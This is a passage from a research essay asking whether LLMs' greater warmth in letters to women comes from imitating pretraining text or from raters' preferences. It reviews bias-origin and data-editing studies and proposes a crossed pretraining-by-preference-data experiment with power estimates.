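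The rater explanation concerns changes between supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference training. Eloundou and colleagues and Yahia and colleagues both have model copies from before and after that period, but they didn't compare warmth in them. Si and colleagues measured something like warmth, but their comparison starts from the base model, so the growth they found could come entirely from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, which would make it a form of imitation.

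Some of the contrast between the shrinking gap in OpenAI's models and the growing gap in the Qwen model could come simply from measuring in percentage points. In the log-odds examples, a gender-blind reward first widened the gap in points and then shrank it. Harmful stereotypes were already uncommon in OpenAI's models before reinforcement learning, and making an uncommon behaviour rarer tends to shrink the gap in points. In the Qwen model, empathy rose from about a quarter of each answer towards a half, where the same difference in log-odds produces a larger gap in points.

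### Limits of before-and-after comparisons

Even a comparison that isolated preference training and measured the gap in log-odds would not fully separate the two explanations. If the gap grew, the cause could be an association the reward model learned in its own pretraining rather than from raters' choices. If the gap stayed the same, raters of older chatbots could still have contributed to it, because those chatbots may have written some of the model's example answers or pretraining text.

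Base models are also difficult to compare fairly with chat models. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how a user's politeness affects the quality of a model's answers, not how polite the answers are. The chat version of Llama 2 70B got 55% of the questions right on a knowledge test with the most polite of eight prompts and 28% with the rudest. To find out whether post-training mattered, the researchers repeated the test with the base version, but they had to reword the prompts to get the required content. They also left out the summarising task because the base model kept writing until it reached the length limit. A difference between the two versions could therefore come from the changed prompts rather than from training.

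Politeness is hard to compare between a base model and a chat model because they need different prompts. A base model might need the opening of a letter to continue, such as "Dear Anna," while a chat model needs a request to write one. That opening already includes part of the greeting the researcher wants to measure. Comparing the model after supervised fine-tuning with the model after preference training avoids much of this problem, because both can follow the same request.

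It can also be hard to find the right earlier version. Yahia and colleagues found that the chat version of OLMo 2 1B was not trained from the main released base version. The base version's weights had almost no similarity to the chat model's, while those of the last mid-training copy had a similarity of 0.995. A researcher who downloaded the main base and chat versions would have been comparing two different training runs.

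A before-and-after comparison usually covers only one run of post-training. The Pythia models show how much gender scores can vary when only the random seed changes during pretraining. The seed may matter less in post-training because the weights change much less, but a small shift in the gap could still be due to chance. To estimate how much of a change is due to the preference data, a developer would have to repeat preference training several times from the same starting model.

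## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Comparing a model before and after preference training can show that a gender gap in politeness grew, but not why. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one part of training, such as the pretraining text or the preference data, and keep the others the same. Researchers have done this for several other biases, and a test for politeness could combine their methods.

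### Two base models fine-tuned on each other's data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether cognitive biases in language models come from the base model or from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. One such bias is anchoring, where a model choosing an allocation level may give a higher figure if the question first mentions 74%. The researchers measured 32 biases by asking each question in a neutral form and in a form meant to trigger the bias, and scored the difference from −1 to 1.

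Researchers chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because the developers' fine-tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. They fine-tuned each base model separately on Tulu-2, the example answers used for OLMo, and on Flan, those used for T5, with three random seeds for each combination. If the example answers caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same answers should resemble each other, whereas if the base model caused them, the resemblance should be between models with the same base.

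The base model mattered more than the example answers. When each model's 32 scores were treated as a point in space, models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Models trained on the same example answers were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models trained on different ones, and grouping models by example answers was not significantly better than grouping them at random. A finer analysis of individual scenarios did find a small but significant effect of the example answers. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B fine-tuned by other developers showed the same overall pattern.

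This is weaker evidence about training text than it seems, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and any of these differences could affect their biases. More importantly for the politeness gap, the experiment compared pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, which both work by imitation. It included no preference training, so it did not test the influence of raters. One of the 32 tests concerned stereotyping, but none measured warmth.

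Itzhak and colleagues also saved computing power by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and by using only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Both choices could have led them to underestimate how much fine-tuning can change. The random seed also made some difference. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

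### Changing pronouns in the training text

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, changed the pretraining text. They had saved copies of their models throughout pretraining and recorded the exact order of the text, so they could retrain an earlier copy on an edited version. For models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 7% of pretraining. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

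The models' preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs fell at every model size. The researchers also used WinoBias, in which a model reads a sentence about two people with different occupations and chooses "him" or "her" for one of them. A score of 50% means no preference for stereotypes. The edited text lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring pronouns that fit stereotypes to favouring pronouns that go against them.

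Biderman and colleagues showed early on that editing text late in pretraining can change what a model associates with gender. But they only replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, which made "she" more common everywhere as well as changing which jobs it appeared with. If half the WinoBias items fit "him" and half fit "her", a model that always answered "her" would score 50% and look unbiased. An experiment on letters should therefore swap genders both ways. Biderman and colleagues also tested only base models, which had not been trained on example answers or raters' preferences, and they did not measure tone.

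Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more targeted edit to the training data of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They identified occupations for which a model showed a gender bias, found documents mentioning those occupations in a short stretch of the pretraining data, and reversed only the pronouns that fit the stereotype. After retraining on that stretch, both models were less biased about male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. They repeated each run three times because even identical runs gave different results.

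In another of their experiments, they removed recent documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", just before the model would have learned it. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would score. The model may have learned the facts from earlier text or from indirect connections. A politeness gap that survived an edit to letters could likewise come from text that the edit missed, so it wouldn't prove that raters were responsible.

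### Changing only the preference labels

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, ran the corresponding experiment on preference data. Their models had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. Only the person's name and pronouns varied. Whenever a preference label went against the gender stereotype, the researchers flipped it with probability *q*. They increased *q* from 0 to 1, trained reward models on the resulting labels, and fine-tuned assistants on the answers the reward models scored highest.

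As *q* rose, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B gave more stereotyped job recommendations. Its film recommendations also became more stereotyped, even though the biased labels were only about jobs. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 showed similar results.

Biased labels are therefore enough to give a model a gender bias that can spread to a task no rater judged. This makes the rater explanation more plausible, because few ordinary comparisons involve letters. Raters who were gentler towards women in other tasks could still influence how a model writes to women. But Gaebler and colleagues put the bias into the labels themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that real raters are biased. Raising *q* had little effect when they replaced the usual neural network reward model with a weighted sum of scores on written criteria.

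### When pretraining changes the effect of later training

Changing one training stage at a time can miss cases where the effect of one stage depends on another. Two studies of safety behaviour have found such interactions between pretraining text and later training.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six versions of OLMo 2 1B that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, the versions refused harmful requests about equally often. During DPO, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32 percentage points over three seeds in the version that ended pretraining on ordinary web text, and by 24 points in the version that ended on safety text. They found a difference in the same direction in Pythia 1B, and when they replaced the AI ratings in the preference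 data with human votes.

A researcher who tested these models only after supervised fine-tuning would have concluded that the last stretch of training text made no difference. The advantage largely disappeared when other text followed the safety text, or when the safety text amounted to only about 0.01% of the model's earlier training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared two models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text plus documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, the second model chose the harmful option more often on one set of questions (51% against 45%). After identical fine-tuning and DPO, the second model chose it less often than the first.

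If politeness worked this way, a model pretrained on text with a large gender gap could end up with a smaller gap than one pretrained on balanced text. A single experiment has to vary both the pretraining text and the preference data to detect this.

### A crossed test for politeness

The following design combines two versions of the pretraining text with three versions of the preference data, which gives six combinations.

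1. **Edit the letters.** Collect letters and emails from before late 2022 in which the recipient's gender is clear. Make a second copy with every recipient's gender reversed, so "Dear Anna" becomes "Dear Tom", "my brother" becomes "my sister", and so on. Leave the sender, the greeting words, the closing and the rest of the wording as they were.
2. **Continue pretraining.** Take one late copy of an open base model and train it in two branches, one on the original letters and one on the swapped letters. Mix in the same ordinary text for both.
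3. **Fine-tune both branches on the same example answers.** Whenever an answer involves a recipient, include it twice, once for a woman and once for a man, with the same wording.
4. **Collect preference data.** Have people compare a warm and a neutral version of the same letter, for recipients of each gender.
5. **Make three versions of the preference data.** Keep one as it is. In another, swap the recipients' genders. In the last, remove every gender cue, for example by replacing "my sister Anna" with "my sibling A." The winning letter stays the same in all three.
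6. **Train each branch on each version with DPO.**
7. **Repeat everything from step 2 with several random seeds.**

Letters that make sense for only one gender, such as congratulations on a pregnancy, are best left out of the first step. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining letters should come at the very end of pretraining and amount to about 1% of the training before them. A much smaller amount might have no measurable effect even if imitation is the main cause of the gap.

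Example answers that are balanced across genders stop supervised fine-tuning from adding its own gap in warmth or politeness. People should write these answers, because a chatbot's answers could pass on its raters' preferences.

Researchers would probably have to collect the preference data themselves. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), no known public preference dataset both identifies its raters and has gender-coded wording in the answers. DPO suits this test better than a separate reward model, because the pretraining text could also affect the result through the reward model. Reward models trained on identical data can still differ if they come from different base models.

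### Measuring each stage and each part of a letter

Researchers should measure the gap separately after continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, because comparing only the base and final models would not show which stage produced it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that, in its narratives about women, sentiment fell by an estimated 0.89 standard deviations for supervised fine-tuning, 1.11 for DPO and 1.23 for later reinforcement learning. If all three figures use the base model as the baseline, most of the fall occurred before any preference training.

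Experiments should also measure warmth separately in the greeting, the closing and the body of the letter, because the gender gaps in each could have different causes. Greetings and closings are fixed phrases that appear in many letters, so they are easy to imitate. Encouragement in the body is less formulaic, and a rater may be more likely to notice it. A single warmth score could combine a gap in closings learned from training text with a gap in the body learned from raters.

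The researchers can decide in advance which phrases in greetings and closings are warm, then count how often they appear. An LLM judge can answer yes or no on whether any sentence in the body expresses affection, care or encouragement. Before the judge reads the text, the researchers should remove the greeting, closing, names and other gendered words. All three measures give rates, which the researchers can convert to log-odds.

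Researchers can prompt the base model with only an email header, such as "To: Anna Reed" and "Subject: Swapping Friday's lunch shift", and let it write the greeting. The fine-tuned models can continue the same headers, so that one measure is identical at every stage of training.

### What each explanation predicts

The numbers in this table are invented. They are log-odds gaps after preference training, and a positive number means the model is warmer to women. The example assumes that the swaps reverse every relevant gender difference. Imitation contributes 0.50 where it is a cause, and raters' preference for more warmth toward women contributes 0.25 where it is present.

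| Pretraining letters | Preference data | Imitation only | Raters only | Both, added together | Both, with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Original | Swapped | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Original | No gender cues | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swapped | Original | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Swapped | Swapped | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.95 |
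| Swapped | No gender cues | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If imitation is the only cause, the gap depends on the letters, and changing the preference data does not affect it. If raters are the only cause, the gap depends on the preference data and disappears when those data contain no gender cues. A gender-blind preference for warmth would leave the gaps in the imitation column unchanged. If both causes operate independently, their effects add, as in the log-odds formula given earlier.

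The interaction in the last column could arise if preference training stops early, because even a gender-blind reward can then widen an inherited gap, in this example by 0.20. When the preference data contain no gender cues, the model learns about warmth from letters to people of unknown gender, so the gap is much less likely to widen.

The researchers needed the version without gender cues to detect this interaction. In both of the last two columns, swapping the preference data changes the gap by 0.50, whichever letters the model learned from. The interaction shows in the last column, where, with the original letters, the result without cues is 0.50 but the other two results average 0.70.

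If the swaps were complete, the model with everything swapped and the model with nothing swapped should have equal and opposite gaps. If the gaps are instead 0.85 and −0.65, their average, 0.10, estimates the part of the gap that neither swap reached, which might come from novels, for example.

This remainder could be large, because the late copy of the base model has already learned from ordinary letters. Training on the swapped letters might therefore shrink the gap without reversing it. A smaller gap in that branch than in the other would be evidence for imitation, even if both branches still wrote more warmly to women.

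### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose a model closes 10% of letters to women and 5% of letters to men warmly. The number of paired prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting this five-point gap, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

7.85 × [*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are now the rates for women and men. This gives about 430 pairs. If the rates are 55% and 50%, it gives about 1,560, because chance variation is greatest near 50%. The formula treats the two letters in a pair as independent, so fewer pairs would be enough if a request that produces a warm letter to a woman also tends to produce one to a man.

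Pauli and colleagues used 150 prompts for messages to balance statistical power against cost. They compared average ratings on a scale, which can reveal smaller differences than a count of closings. With 150 pairs, a researcher counting closings would have only about a 38% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 5%.

Comparing two models takes more prompts. In the invented example, swapping the preference data changes the log-odds gap by 0.50. Detecting that change would take about 500 pairs for each model if about half of letters have warm closings, and about 2,000 if 10% of letters to women and 5% of letters to men have them. The pairs should cover many different requests, since we would learn little about letters in general by repeating a few requests.

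Extra prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. If the gap varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2 (also an invented figure), five runs per combination would put a difference of 0.50 about four standard errors from zero. Variation can be much larger for a narrow measure than for a broad one. Yahia and colleagues found that across ten Pythia models differing only in seed, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 4 points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.

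With five seeds, the whole test needs ten runs of continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, followed by 30 runs of DPO. Pretraining from scratch would be very expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so ten would take about 200,000. But they found that changing only the last 10% of base-model training captured most of the benefit of adding documents about well-behaved AI systems. Lu and colleagues got clear results by changing only 500 million tokens in a much smaller model.

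### Models open enough for the test

OLMo 2 is probably the best model for these experiments. Its developers have published the pretraining text and the checkpoints of the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter models from every stage, including after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and later reinforcement learning. Nadkarni and colleagues have already retrained it on edited text, and Lu and colleagues have taken the 1B model through altered pretraining, followed by fine-tuning and DPO.

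The Pythia models come with 154 saved copies each and a tool that reproduces the exact order of their training text, the Pile. But Biderman and colleagues did no post-training, so a researcher would have to add both of its stages.

These models are far smaller than commercial assistants, and a larger model might learn subtler differences between letters to women and men. Their usual preference data are also a problem because Lu and colleagues mainly used the AI ratings in UltraFeedback. A test with that dataset would show how much AI raters contribute to the gap, not how much human raters do.

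### Cheaper tests

#### The same letters with different raters

Researchers who can't pretrain a model can have different people judge the same answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then used DPO to train separate models on women's and men's ratings. Across seven language models, training on women's toxicity ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than training on men's (a difference of 0.035, p = 0.002). Emotional awareness, the measure closest to warmth, did not differ significantly between models trained on women's and men's ratings (p = 0.860).

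This shows that raters' gender can affect a model but, like the POPQUORN study of email politeness, it compares groups of raters, not recipients.

A better version for politeness would randomly give each pair of letters a woman's or a man's name before showing it to a rater. The researchers would then remove the names and train one model on the choices made for women and another on the choices made for men. The two models' training data would contain identical letters and differ only in the raters' choices. If the first model became warmer overall than the second, the raters must have wanted more warmth for women.

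The researchers should also keep every rating. Ali and colleagues found that training on all individual ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes. A slight preference for warmth could also depend on how the researchers combine ratings.

This test would show that people have the preference and that training can pass it on. It would leave open whether the raters AI companies hired had the same preference, and whether the companies' instructions suppressed or encouraged it.

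#### Gender-swapped letters and a reward model

Another test that takes little compute uses the four scores described earlier to measure how much more a reward model rewards warmth in a letter to a woman than in the same letter to a man. With a β of 10, an average difference of 0.05 would add 0.5 to the log-odds gap. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.5 across letters, detecting that average would take about 800 letters.

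To check whether a reward model's preference for greater warmth toward women came from raters or from pretraining, a researcher could train two reward models from the same base model, one on the original preference data and one on a copy without gender cues. If both rewarded warmth more for women, and by the same amount, the preference probably came from pretraining. If only the first did, it probably came from the raters.

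This test doesn't require training an assistant, but it examines only one step of the process. An assistant might not fully learn the reward model's preference, and public reward models may differ from the private ones used to train commercial chatbots.

#### Languages with different letter conventions

The imitation explanation predicts that the model's gap will be larger in languages whose speakers write more differently to women and men. Pauli and colleagues' comparison of 16 languages wasn't designed to test this, because it used English requests and ranked countries by general gender inequality. A more direct test would count warm greetings and closings in real letters in each language, calculate a log-odds gap for each, and compare those gaps with the model's when the requests are in the same language as the letters.

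The test works best on a model whose example answers and preference data are all in English, because raters who judged only English letters can't have taught the model a convention that exists only in Turkish or Danish. If the model's gap between genders still matched the gap in letters people write in each language, the differences between languages would almost certainly come from pretraining text. In a model with raters in every language, the same result could come from either pretraining text or raters, because Danish raters know Danish conventions.

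Similar gaps in every language would be harder to interpret, because the model could have carried over a pattern from English. With only 15 languages, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between letters and models could easily go undetected.
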